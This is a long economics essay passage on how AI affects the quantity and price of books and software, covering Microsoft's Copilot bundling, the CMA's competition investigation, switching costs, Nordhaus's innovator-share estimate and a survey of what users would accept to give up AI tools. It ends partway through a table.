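Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, explain why readers may gain even if most of the new books are bad. Nobody can tell in advance which books will succeed. If publishers could, they would already have published the favourites, and the extra books would add little. Suppose publishers bring out 1,000 novels and one in 100 becomes a favourite. If they then bring out another 2,000, each with a quarter of that chance, readers have 15 favourites instead of 10, even though the success rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

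Recorded music is an earlier example. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel describe how digital production and distribution tripled the number of new music products in the United States. They call the benefit from music that nobody would have released at the old cost "the long tail in production". The better-known long tail is the benefit from online shops stocking obscure titles that already exist.

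How much consumers gain depends heavily on how good the additional products are. In the simplest version of the demand model that Reimers and Waldfogel use, consumer surplus is proportional to ln(1 + V), where V is the combined appeal of everything on sale. Suppose V starts at 1 and the number of books then triples.

| | V | ln(1 + V) | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 0.69 | |
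| New books as appealing as the old | 3.0 | 1.39 | +100% |
| New books a tenth as appealing | 1.2 | 0.79 | +14% |

The simple model somewhat overstates the value of new products, because it treats even a near-copy as adding to readers' choice. Reimers and Waldfogel use a version in which some books can be closer substitutes than others. The formula above also leaves out the time people spend searching through the extra titles.

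The paper measured how much people read each book by its number of Amazon ratings, adjusted for its time on sale. The main sample had 333,000 e-books, chosen to represent about 10 million published between 2020 and 2025. Average readership per book fell as the number of releases grew. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, the 100 most popular new books in each category and month were read about as much as before, and the next 1,000 were read more. The paper estimated that AI could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half.

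The latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, reaches a much less optimistic conclusion. Books containing AI text made up more than half of releases in 2025, but they attracted fewer readers than other books and raised consumer surplus "only modestly". Most of the difference in readership arose because the people using AI were largely authors whose books would have attracted fewer readers anyway. There was little sign that AI displaced good work by established authors, who wrote about as many books without AI as before and published more in total.

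In many categories of software, more variety probably benefits users less than it does in books. A reader who finishes one thriller wants another, but a firm with a working payroll program doesn't want a second. The largest gains should come where no suitable program existed, as with the scheduling program for veterinary clinics in the earlier example. Unlike books, programs also need upkeep, and an abandoned app may stop working after an update to the phone's operating system.

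### Software that never reaches a store

App stores don't record the programs that businesses buy directly or write for their own use, including any that replace software they used to buy. They also miss most programs that people make for themselves. Demirer and colleagues left out vibe-coding tools such as Replit and Lovable, whose users are mostly not programmers, and studied only developers who were already active on GitHub, so their results don't measure how much software newcomers are making.

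RevenueCat, which sells subscription tools to app developers, ran an informal test in which it invited all its staff, including non-engineers, to build an app with AI tools and publish it by the end of January. Of the 44 who signed up, close to 30 finished an app, and 12 got one into a store in time. The test was small, and most people would probably find the task harder than a software company's staff did. Still, more than half of the finished apps missed the deadline, which fits the finding that writing the code is no longer the slowest part.

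People who make programs for themselves avoid much of that later work. They already know what the program should do, test it by using it, and don't need to advertise it or support strangers. Such a program can be worthwhile with a single user, although it would look like a failure in an app store's figures.

Suppose a music teacher builds a program that plans lessons and saves her two hours a month. If her time is worth $20 an hour, the program is worth $480 a year to her. If building it takes 16 hours and a $20 one-month AI subscription, the total cost is $340, so she gains $140 in the first year. In later years she gains up to $480 a year, less the value of any time she spends repairing it. If building it without AI would have taken 100 hours, or $2,000 of her time, she would probably have kept planning lessons by hand.

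None of this appears in sales, downloads or ratings. The rise in coding activity on GitHub may include some of these programs, but a public project there could equally be an experiment its maker abandoned after a day. A better estimate would require asking people what they have built, how often they use it and how long it took to make.

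## What software buyers pay, and how suppliers keep prices up

Established software has not generally become cheaper, even though coding has. Several large suppliers have raised their list prices since 2023, often while adding AI features. But some suppliers now discount the AI features themselves or include them for a few dollars.

### What official price indexes can measure

US statisticians track software prices in three ways. The consumer price index covers the software and accessories that households buy. The producer price index measures what software publishers receive. The national accounts use price indexes, called deflators, to split changes in software spending into changes in price and changes in quantity.

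All three have trouble with a subscription that gains an AI assistant. Suppose the price rises from $70 to $100 a year. If statisticians give the assistant no value, they record a 43% rise. If they value it at $20, they compare $100 with $90 and record an 11% rise. If they value it at $40, they compare $100 with $110 and record a 9% fall. Whether the measured price rises or falls depends on how they value a feature that some subscribers use daily and others never open.

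The producer price index usually adjusts for quality using the extra cost of making the improved product. That works for a car with a better engine. But a new software feature costs almost nothing to copy, and AI has made it cheaper to write, so the method may make only a small adjustment for a feature that buyers value highly.

Programs that firms write for themselves have no selling price, so national accountants have traditionally relied heavily on programmers' pay to estimate their cost. If AI lets a programmer on the same salary write twice as much, the cost of each program halves, but an index of pay doesn't change. Official indexes are therefore weak evidence on whether AI has made software cheaper, whether they rise or fall.

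### What large suppliers charge

List prices are easier to interpret, although they too are not adjusted for changes in quality. The table gives some US examples. The household prices are per year, and the others are per user per month.

| Plan | Date of change | Old price | New price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Personal (household) | January 2025 | $69.99 | $99.99 | 43% |
| Microsoft 365 Family (household) | January 2025 | $99.99 | $129.99 | 30% |
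| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | July 2026 | $6 | $7 | 17% |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard | July 2026 | $12.50 | $14 | 12% |
| Microsoft 365 E3 (large firms) | July 2026 | $36 | $39 | 8% |
| Microsoft 365 E5 (large firms) | July 2026 | $57 | $60 | 5% |
| Google Workspace Business Standard | January 2025 | $12 | $14 | 17% |

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, raised list prices by an average of 9% in 2023 and 6% in 2025, a combined increase of nearly 16%.

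Some of the increases only made up for inflation. Microsoft had charged $69.99 for the Personal plan since 2014, and US consumer prices rose by about a third between then and January 2025, so the new price was only about 7% higher in real terms. Microsoft had last raised the price of E3 in March 2022, and consumer prices had risen by more than 8% since then. The real price of office software has therefore not risen sharply, but a large fall in development costs should have lowered it if suppliers were passing the saving on.

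In its June 2026 submission to Britain's CMA, Microsoft (2026) also pointed to improvements, counting more than 1,100 new features in Microsoft 365 and related products over the previous year. That count doesn't measure what the features are worth to users, and most people use only a small part of an office suite.

Large firms rarely pay list price, so changes in discounts matter as much as changes in the list price. In November 2025 Microsoft stopped giving its biggest customers automatic volume discounts on online services. Licensing consultants, who are paid to help firms negotiate, put the lost discount at roughly 6% to 12%. A firm that got 12% off the $36 list price of E3 paid $31.68. If it had to pay the new list price of $39, its cost would rise by 23%, nearly three times the increase in the list price.

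### Where prices have come down

Google's price change in the table was also a large cut for some firms. Until January 2025, the Business Standard plan cost $12 per user, and Google's AI assistant, Gemini, cost another $20. Google then included Gemini in the plan and charged $14. The price fell by 56% for firms that had been buying the assistant and rose by 17% for those that hadn't.

Microsoft launched its business assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, at $30 per user per month in 2023 and introduced a $21 version for smaller firms in December 2025. Discounting then spread. The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI* reports new offers from Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday to customers who had become choosier about AI tools and were tired of pricing changes. These discounts apply to AI products, where buyers have several alternatives, and don't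 show that word processing or payroll software has become cheaper.

Firms can also threaten to write their own replacements. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it had stopped using Salesforce and planned to drop Workday, which supplies personnel software. He explained in March 2025 that Klarna had gathered its data into its own systems, built partly with AI coding tools, and still bought software from other suppliers, including Deel for personnel. It had not replaced the two products with an AI model, as many people had assumed. He doubted that most companies would do the same as Klarna.

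Retool reported in 2026 that 35% of the companies it surveyed had replaced at least one bought product with software they built themselves. Retool sells tools for building in-house software, so it benefits if people think such replacement is common. One product may also be a small part of a company's software budget.

Whether a firm saves money by building its own software depends heavily on its size. Suppose an expenses program costs $10 per user per month, and AI lets a firm write its own for $40,000 and maintain it for $15,000 a year. A firm with 200 staff pays $24,000 a year in subscriptions, so building would save it $9,000 a year and it would need more than four years to recover the $40,000. A firm with 2,000 staff pays $240,000 a year and would recover the money in about two months. The large firm can use the option of building to get a discount, but the small firm benefits only if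 the supplier lowers its price for everyone.

### Putting AI into a dearer plan

A supplier that adds an AI assistant to every subscription can raise the price for people who would never have bought it separately. Suppose a company has 100 subscribers, and the assistant costs it $5 a year for each person who uses it. Forty of them value the assistant at $50 a year and 60 have no use for it. The company can sell the assistant as an extra for $30 or include it in every plan and raise the price by $30. All 100 stay either way, because they would rather pay $30 more than take the time and trouble to switch to another program.

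| | Sold as an extra | Included in every plan |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $1,200 | $3,000 |
| Cost of running the assistant | $200 | $200 |
| Gain to the 40 who use it | $800 | $800 |
| Loss to the 60 who don't | $0 | $1,800 |

If AI models then get cheaper and the assistant costs $1 a year to run instead of $5, the company saves $160. It doesn't need to share the saving with subscribers, because the size of the price rise depended on how reluctant they were to leave, not on what the assistant cost.

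Bundling also protects the company from rival assistants. A subscriber whose plan already includes an assistant will pay $20 for another only if it is worth $20 more to them than the included one, so a rival that is slightly better and much cheaper to run may still sell nothing.

Bundling harms users when it brings a large price rise that they can't easily refuse, but a small enough rise can leave users better off overall. If the rise were $2 a year instead of $30, the 60 would lose $120 in total and the 40 would gain $1,920.

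Microsoft's household plans led to a court case on this point. When Microsoft added Copilot to the plans in Australia, it raised the annual price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and that of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Up to six people can share the Family plan, but only the account's owner could use Copilot.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had told about 2.7 million subscribers that they must accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also had a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, but according to the ACCC subscribers saw it only after they had begun to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 for not being clearer and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to Classic.

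If all 2.7 million had stayed on the more expensive plans for a year, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million. That is an upper limit on what they lost, since some wanted Copilot and others found the Classic plan. The price rise partly relied on households not knowing they had a cheaper option.

Carolino (2026), in *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft*, reports that the court rejected a man's private claim about statements in three of Microsoft's emails. That ruling does not settle the allegations in the separate case brought by the regulator, the ACCC.

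In a similar dispute in Britain, the CMA opened a consumer-protection investigation in July 2026 into whether Microsoft had misled household subscribers when it raised prices and added Copilot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*). The question is again whether Microsoft obscured the Classic plan. Microsoft says that for firms, Copilot is an optional paid extra that each firm's administrators control.

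### Charging by use instead of by user

Most business software is priced per user, so suppliers stand to lose revenue if AI lets their customers employ fewer people. Many suppliers have added charges for each task an AI agent carries out. Salesforce launched its customer-service agent in 2024 at $2 per conversation.

Suppose a retailer has 100 support staff and pays $100 a month for each one's software, a total of $10,000 a month. An AI agent then takes on 2,000 of their conversations a month, and the retailer reduces its support staff to 60. Its monthly bill for user licences falls to $6,000, but it pays $4,000 for the agent's conversations. The retailer pays 40 fewer salaries, but its software still costs $10,000 a month.

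Suppose each conversation uses 10 cents' worth of AI models, and their price falls by 90%. The supplier's monthly cost for the models drops from $200 to $20. The retailer still pays $4,000, because its contract sets a price per conversation, not per token. It may accept that price if paying an employee to handle the same conversation would cost $5. The supplier can keep basing its price on the wages it saves its customers until another supplier offers a comparable agent for less.

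One such rival is Intercom, another maker of customer-service software, which charges 99 cents only when its agent resolves a customer's question. Salesforce added a different pricing scheme in 2025, at 10 cents per action. Firms can't easily compare prices charged per conversation, per solved problem and per action. Salvador (2026), in *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*, notes that suppliers are adding usage charges to existing subscriptions, so buyers have to compare the total cost of a working system.

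Charging by use can suit a small firm that needs an agent a few times a month. It also makes the firm more likely to pass a later price cut on to its own customers, as in the earlier supermarket example.

### Control of data and connections

A firm's messages, files and customer records are often stored in one supplier's software. Other companies' tools are useless without access to that data, and that supplier decides who gets access and on what terms.

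Suppose the supplier sells an AI search tool for $20 per user, and an independent company offers an equally good one for $8. If the supplier charges $10 per user for access to the data, the independent tool costs the buyer $18. The supplier can keep its customers by cutting its own price to just under $18. If cheaper AI models later allow the independent company to halve its price to $4, the buyer's cost falls by only 22%, to $14, because the access charge hasn't changed.

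Limits on access can have the same effect as a fee. In 2025 Salesforce, which owns the messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop other companies' tools from copying and storing customers' messages in bulk. This affected Glean, whose product searches a firm's data across many programs. Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data, which is a real concern because years of messages could leak from an outside company that stores them. But Salesforce also sells AI tools that search Slack.

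The CMA's *Invitation to Comment* (2026), which opened its investigation of Microsoft's business software, raised the possibility that Microsoft's own products get deeper access to data than rivals' products do, but accepted that close integration can improve security and performance. Microsoft replied that outside developers use the same connection points as its own teams. The company has adopted the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI agents to data and other programs.

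Open connections help most when a buyer wants to add a tool. A firm that connects Anthropic's Claude to its Microsoft files still pays for Microsoft 365. It gets a choice of AI assistant, but no better deal on email and spreadsheets unless it could also do without Microsoft's versions.

### The cost of leaving

Salvador lists what a firm has to pay for besides the new subscription when it changes supplier: staff training, connections to its other systems, security administration and moving the data. If a firm plans over a fixed number of months, the most that its supplier can charge before it leaves is:

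highest price = rival's price + (cost of switching ÷ number of users ÷ number of months)

Suppose a firm with 200 staff pays $30 per user per month for software. A new company, with help from AI, writes an equally good product and sells it for $15. Switching would save the firm $36,000 a year, or $108,000 over three years, but it would cost $150,000, so the firm stays with its current supplier.

Spread over 200 users and 36 months, the switching cost is $20.83 per user per month. The existing supplier could charge up to $35.83 before the firm left, so it can keep its price at $30 without losing the customer. The new company's lower price reflects cheaper development, but the firm gets none of that saving. New firms have nothing to move, so they can take the $15 offer at once.

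The new company could offer to pay the switching cost, but it would then have to recover $150,000 from a customer who pays $36,000 a year and might leave first. A company with thin margins can't afford many such offers.

### Britain's investigation of Microsoft

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software. Its cloud inquiry had recommended considering the same status for cloud services. The proposal covers five types of software, and the CMA published estimates of their UK scale when it opened the investigation in May.

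| Type of software | Main Microsoft products | UK scale, mostly financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Office suite | Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams | 20–30 million users in organisations |
| PC operating system | Windows 11 | $0.5–1 billion in revenue |
| Server operating system | Windows Server | 30–40% of use on Microsoft's own cloud in 2024 |
| Database | SQL Server | $0.5–1 billion from bundles that include it |
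| Security | Entra ID, Intune, Defender | 20–30 million users, $1–1.5 billion in revenue |

Households are outside the investigation.

The CMA provisionally concluded that Microsoft's strength comes from barriers to switching (Reuters, *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*, 2026). According to Woollacott's *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (2026), these barriers include Microsoft's commercial practices and the advantages of products that work well together. The CMA is still examining whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether other suppliers can compete fairly with Copilot.

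The CMA also commissioned interviews and similar research on customers' ability to switch, according to its *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). Such research can identify what stops customers from leaving, but measuring how much more they pay as a result would need data on prices and profits. The CMA said at the start that it planned to assess profitability.

Competitors and customers have supplied further evidence, much of it from people with an interest in the outcome. One submission, *Anonymous provider of AI services* (2026), cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Microsoft 365 has 77% of the market for firms' online office software. The submission also puts the UK public sector's spending on Microsoft licences at £1.9 billion in 2024–25, so a 1% price rise would cost taxpayers £19 million a year. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes responses ranging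 from one by a parish council to one about a £60 million public-sector bill.

A share of 77% doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since a better product would also win a large share. Microsoft argues that its customers have plenty of choice. Google Workspace competes with its office suite, Linux runs on more than two thirds of the processor capacity customers use on Microsoft's cloud, and specialists such as CrowdStrike have built large security businesses. Microsoft also cites Okta, a company that manages logins, which reports that 48% of its customers use both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace.

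The Okta figure is weak evidence about the typical firm. Companies often buy Okta's product because they use software from several suppliers and want one login for all of it, so its customers are more likely than other firms to mix products. Firms that use both suites also still pay Microsoft. The Linux figure is stronger evidence of competition for new programs, but a firm with an old program written for Windows Server may have to rewrite the program before the firm can benefit.

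Microsoft rejected the proposed decision and told Reuters that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable". It had earlier objected to treating five different products as one activity. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, also called the category too broad in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026). The objection has some merit, because a firm can replace its security software much more easily than its operating system. But assessing each product alone would miss the CMA's main concern, which is the discounts and technical links that tie the products together.

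The CMA published responses to its proposal on 2 December 2026 and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Designation would not be a finding of wrongdoing or change any customer's contract, and the CMA would have to consult separately on each rule. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists cloud licensing, connections with other products, AI features and security software as the areas for possible further work.

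The European Union has already tried one remedy. Microsoft promised to sell its office suites at a lower price without Teams, its chat and meetings program, and has voluntarily done so worldwide. The size of the reduction matters a great deal. If a suite costs $30 with Teams and $28 without, a firm that buys the suite without Teams and a $5 rival pays $33. The rival has to be worth $3 more to that firm than Teams, even if the rival costs less to supply.

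### Could AI agents make it cheaper to leave?

An AI agent can convert files, rewrite the small programs that connect one system to another, and test the results. If it did this well, the barriers the CMA describes would shrink without new rules.

Agents reduce only part of the cost, though. Suppose $60,000 of the $150,000 in the example above is for technical work and the other $90,000 is for training, security checks and disruption while staff learn the new system. The table shows the highest price the existing supplier could charge without losing the firm to the $15 rival.

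| | Cost of switching | Highest price per user | Annual saving from today's $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | $150,000 | $35.83 | $0 |
| AI cuts the technical work by 80% | $102,000 | $29.17 | $2,000 |
| AI halves all the costs | $75,000 | $25.42 | $11,000 |
| AI cuts all the costs by 80% | $30,000 | $19.17 | $26,000 |

In the second row, the firm would now gain by leaving, but the supplier could keep it with a discount of less than a dollar per user per month. Savings would be much larger only if AI also reduced the human part of the cost. It may do so to some extent, since an assistant can answer questions about an unfamiliar program, and staff who instruct an agent in plain English have fewer menus to learn.

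A firm can also get the savings in the table without switching suppliers. A supplier that believes its customer could leave has to offer a better price, as OpenAI did when its users could switch to cheaper models. A low switching rate would then be a poor measure of how much AI had helped buyers, and renewal prices would be a better one.

Progress will probably be slower than the table implies, for two reasons. First, old systems are the hardest to move, and the customer-support software company in the previous section found that AI raised output much less in its older code than in its newer code. Second, AI is giving customers more to lose by switching. The CMA says that features which learn from a customer's use become more valuable the longer the customer has them. A firm that has built 50 agents inside Copilot would have to rebuild or convert them if it switched, as well as convert its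 files.

Microsoft told the CMA that AI is "dramatically lowering the barriers to building" business software, so small start-ups can now compete with established products. It also pointed to the 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Cheaper building does produce more rivals, and new firms can choose among them freely. But in the example, the 200-person firm stays with its current supplier even though the $15 rival already exists. ChatGPT's popularity also puts little pressure on the price of Excel while most firms pay for both. The pressure would grow if staff began to do their calculations and write their documents in ChatGPT, because their employers could then cancel some of their Microsoft licences.

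Large firms are likely to benefit from easier switching before small ones do. A bank with 50,000 staff can pay for a trial migration and use the results in its next price negotiation. A ten-person firm usually pays the list price, so it benefits only when enough similar customers start leaving to make the supplier cut that price.

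## How the gains divide between users and providers

Switching costs help some software companies keep the savings from cheaper development, but across the economy, companies that innovate seem to keep very little. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that US innovators kept 2.2% of the gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest reached buyers through lower prices. A recent survey on AI chatbots also suggests that users get most of the benefit, although its headline figures are fragile.

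### Where the 2.2% comes from

Suppose a new process cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $90, and competition had previously held the price at $100. Nordhaus assumes that the innovator keeps a fraction α of the saving, so the new price is:

new price = new cost + α × (old cost − new cost)

If α is 7%, the price is $90.70. The innovator keeps 70 cents on each sale and the buyer saves $9.30.

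The innovator's share then shrinks as patents expire and rivals copy the process or improve on it. Nordhaus assumes this share falls at a rate λ, so after θ years the innovator keeps αe^(−λθ) of the saving. If λ is 20% a year, the 70 cents falls to 26 cents after five years and 9 cents after ten.

New innovations keep arriving, however. If they cut costs at a steady rate of h a year, the extra profit margin settles at:

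extra margin = α × h/(λ − h)

Nordhaus used this relationship to estimate α. If innovators kept much of the gain, profits would be noticeably higher when productivity was growing fast. He found only a weak link between profits and productivity growth in US businesses outside farming. Eight versions of the calculation gave values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%, and he used 7% as his central figure. The extra profit was between 0.4% and 0.7% of output.

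He couldn't estimate λ from the same data. Profits and productivity rise together in booms and fall together in recessions, and his attempts to separate this cycle from the effect of innovation produced negative rates of erosion. He assumed 20% a year instead, which fits data on how long companies keep renewing their patents.

The last step adds up the gains over time. Nordhaus assumed that the economy grows at 3% a year (g) and discounted future profits at 10% a year (r). A simple formula for the innovator's share of the total is:

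share = α × (r − g)/(λ + r − g)

This gives 1.8% if α is 7%, and 2.2% if α is 8.3%, the average of the eight estimates. Nordhaus's range is 1.3% to 3.3%.

The 2.2% counts only profits above the normal return for the risk. If a company spends $1 billion on a risky product and earns exactly the return investors required, Nordhaus records no captured gain. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* cites the 2.2% to defend innovators' profits, and argues that a $1 billion project with a one-in-ten chance of success has to promise more than $10 billion. The point about risk is fair, but the 2.2% excludes the normal return for risk, so innovators' total share is larger.

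### Why software may not fit the average

The share of gains that companies keep can vary widely between industries even if it averages 2.2%. For example, the average would be 2.2% if industries producing 95% of the gains kept 1% of them and industries producing the other 5% kept 25%. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) contrasts weather forecasting, where nobody owns the new knowledge, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let companies keep a large part of the gain.

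The table applies the formula to different assumptions.

| Share kept at first (α) | Yearly erosion (λ) | Innovator's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 5% | 29% |

Nordhaus suspected that computing and software companies kept a smaller share of the gains than average, because entry was easy and information is cheap to copy. Competing with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* once took a large team of scholars and editors, but by 2004 some online encyclopaedias were free. His argument has held up well for reference works but fits office suites less well, because of the switching costs. In the earlier example of a program with 100 potential users, a supplier with no rivals takes two thirds of the surplus, before development costs. When competition drives the price down to $5, suppliers take less than a tenth.

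Nordhaus's method could also miss this kind of profit. It starts from a perfectly competitive industry in which doubling the inputs doubles the output, which describes software poorly. It also detects captured gains only when profits move with productivity growth. If a company earned the same monopoly profit on an old program every year for 20 years, average profits would be higher but the estimate of α wouldn't change.

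Productivity statistics miss much of the benefit from new and free products, so they understate what buyers gain. For software, it isn't clear whether this error or the opposite one is larger.

### Have markups risen since?

Nordhaus's data end in 2001, and sellers may now keep a larger share of the gains if markups rose sharply afterwards. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated in 2020 that the average US company's markup rose from 21% of marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. They calculated markups from the ratio of a company's sales to its cost of goods sold, adjusted for how much output the inputs included in that cost produce.

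Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, repeated the calculation and found that the original code had dropped 27% of the observations, which the original article did not mention. Most came from companies that don't report selling and administrative costs separately. When they restored the missing observations and excluded financial companies, the average markup rose only from just under 30% in the mid-1980s to about 35% in 2016.

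It makes sense to exclude financial companies because the data usually include the interest they receive in sales but leave the interest they pay out of the cost of goods sold. The method therefore gives Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, a markup of 2,130% in 2016. De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few pharmaceutical companies had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got much the same results.

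Economists still disagree about the wider trend in market power. Baker and Scott Morton argue that several methods, each with different weaknesses, all show it growing in the United States for decades. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explains why markup estimates differ so much. The markup is what remains after economists estimate how a company turns inputs into output, so any error in the data or the model affects it. Even a correct estimate doesn't show whether a markup rewards innovation or comes from barriers to entry.

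In Benkard and colleagues' reanalysis, existing companies' markups fell on average, but sales shifted towards companies with high markups, and the highest markups rose further. The last two findings matter more for software than the average does. Adhami, Brouillette and Rockall also point to growing evidence that a company's markup rises with its market share. Nordhaus's 2.2% is therefore a more plausible guide to a crowded market, such as to-do list apps, than to one where a single supplier has most of the customers.

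### What Americans would accept to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and their co-authors asked American users of AI tools directly whether they would give up all such tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for a sum of money. They surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one hypothetical offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

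The smallest payment for which a user would give a product up is their willingness to accept (WTA). Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve to the answers, which can be written as:

share of users who refuse = 1/(1 + (p/m)^β)

Here p is the sum offered, m is the median WTA, and β measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The mean WTA is the area under the curve between $0 and $500.

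| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. For 2026, $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $19 billion comes from the extra users, valued at the 2025 mean, and $37 billion from the rise in the mean. Lower prices probably explain little of it, because most users pay nothing. Better models and more frequent use are more likely reasons.

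The paper has two inconsistencies. The 2025 median is $3.39 in the table, a fivefold rise, but $2.27 in two places in the text, a rise of more than threefold. The conclusion gives the growth in users as 21%, while the table implies 17%. Neither inconsistency affects the totals, which exclude people aged 65 and over because the population figure covers only ages 18 to 64.

### Why the mean depends on the cap

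Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't report β, but the published median and mean imply that it was about 0.41 in 2026. A curve with β below 1 has no finite mean. At this β, doubling a high offer reduces the share of users who refuse it by only about a quarter. The range from $1,000 to $2,000 is twice as wide as the range from $500 to $1,000, and the curve is about three quarters as high, so it adds about 1.5 times as much to the mean. Each further doubling adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit.

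The answer therefore depends on the highest dollar value included in the calculation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used $500, their highest offer. The table shows the results for the same curve with other caps.

| Highest value counted | Mean WTA per month | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $65 | $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $280 billion |
| $5,000 | $590 | $820 billion |
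| No limit | Infinite | Infinite |

Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 increases the mean by about 60%. Even with the $500 cap, about 70% of the mean comes from users the curve places above $500, who are each counted at $500.

The curve implies that 17.5% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% of the people offered that amount did, so it probably overstates the share of users with high valuations. Since no more than 12% should refuse $1,000 either, raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 could add at most 12% × $500, or $60, to the mean, compared with about $77 under the curve.

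Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the cap conservative because some people want more than $500, which is right if the answers are literally true. But some people may refuse any offer because they dislike the question or don't take it seriously, and every 1% of respondents who do this adds $5 to the mean. If the seven sums were assigned evenly, about 270 people were offered $500 and about 33 of them, or 12%, refused. Taken literally, those refusals alone would imply a surplus of at least $83 billion a year across the country.

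The median doesn't have this problem. Half of users would give up all AI tools for a month for about $11 or less, and on the fitted curve more than a quarter would do it for $1. If every user had the median value, the total would be about $16 billion a year. That is too low, probably by a lot, because some high values must be real. A freelance programmer, for example, could easily lose more than $500 of income in a month without AI. But the survey doesn't show whether $172 billion is close.

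The estimate could also be too high, since people often overstate how much they value something when no money changes hands. But respondents may forget the AI inside search engines and other products, and they might want more than 12 times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year, both of which would make the estimate too low.

### What providers receive

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with global revenue of $14.2 billion and conclude that consumers capture most of the gains. They describe the $14.2 billion as the 2025 consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but their source, Gartner (2025), is a July 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models, not limited to consumers. The figure is also too small to be the whole industry's revenue, since OpenAI alone took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion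 in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Newer figures from Gartner (2026) imply that this spending was about $13 billion in 2025 and will be about $28 billion in 2026.

Businesses spend far more on AI than that. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives to estimate that private American firms will spend about $280 billion in 2026. Its figure for spending per employee in 2025 implies a total of roughly $184 billion for that year. Only part of this spending reaches AI providers, because the survey also counts hardware, training and IT staff.

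This spending is not comparable with the $172 billion, however, because firms' spending buys benefits for firms, and a survey of individuals leaves out most of those benefits. A fair comparison would use revenue and surplus from the same customers.

A rough estimate is possible for individuals. If the quarter of users with a paid subscription each paid $20 a month, American users would pay about $7 billion a year, or an average of $5 a month across all users, including those who pay nothing. The true figure could be higher or lower, since some plans cost $8 and others $200, and employers pay for some subscriptions.

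| Estimate of users' surplus | Surplus per year | Providers' revenue as a share of surplus plus revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Every user at the median | $16 billion | 30% |
| Mean with a $200 cap | $90 billion | 7% |
| Mean with a $500 cap | $172 billion | 4% |
| Mean with a $1,000 cap | $280 billion | 2% |

Individual users keep most of the value in every row, so that conclusion is much safer than the $172 billion.

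Competition probably explains why providers collect so little. Survey respondents said how much money they would want in return for giving up every AI tool at once. Someone who wants $100 to do that might give up ChatGPT alone for almost nothing, because they could use Gemini instead. Consistent with this, respondents' valuations didn't differ significantly by which tool they used. A provider can charge only for what its product offers beyond the alternatives. If the main providers merged or all withdrew their free versions, they could take much more of the same surplus.

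Brynjolfsson and colleagues see their result as consistent with Nordhaus, whose estimate they round up to "around 3%". But Nordhaus counted profits above a normal return, while the AI comparison counts revenue, from which providers still have to pay for computers and research. OpenAI's share in 2025 was negative on Nordhaus's measure.

### How much investors pay

When a provider runs at a loss, its investors cover the difference, so some of the users' surplus may be a transfer from those investors. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026), show a loss of about $38.5 billion. That figure includes accounting charges from OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, which did not make ChatGPT cheaper, so the operating loss is more useful here. The table divides the breakdown in *OpenAI财务数据*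 (杨, 2026) by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Total | Per weekly user |
|---|---|---|
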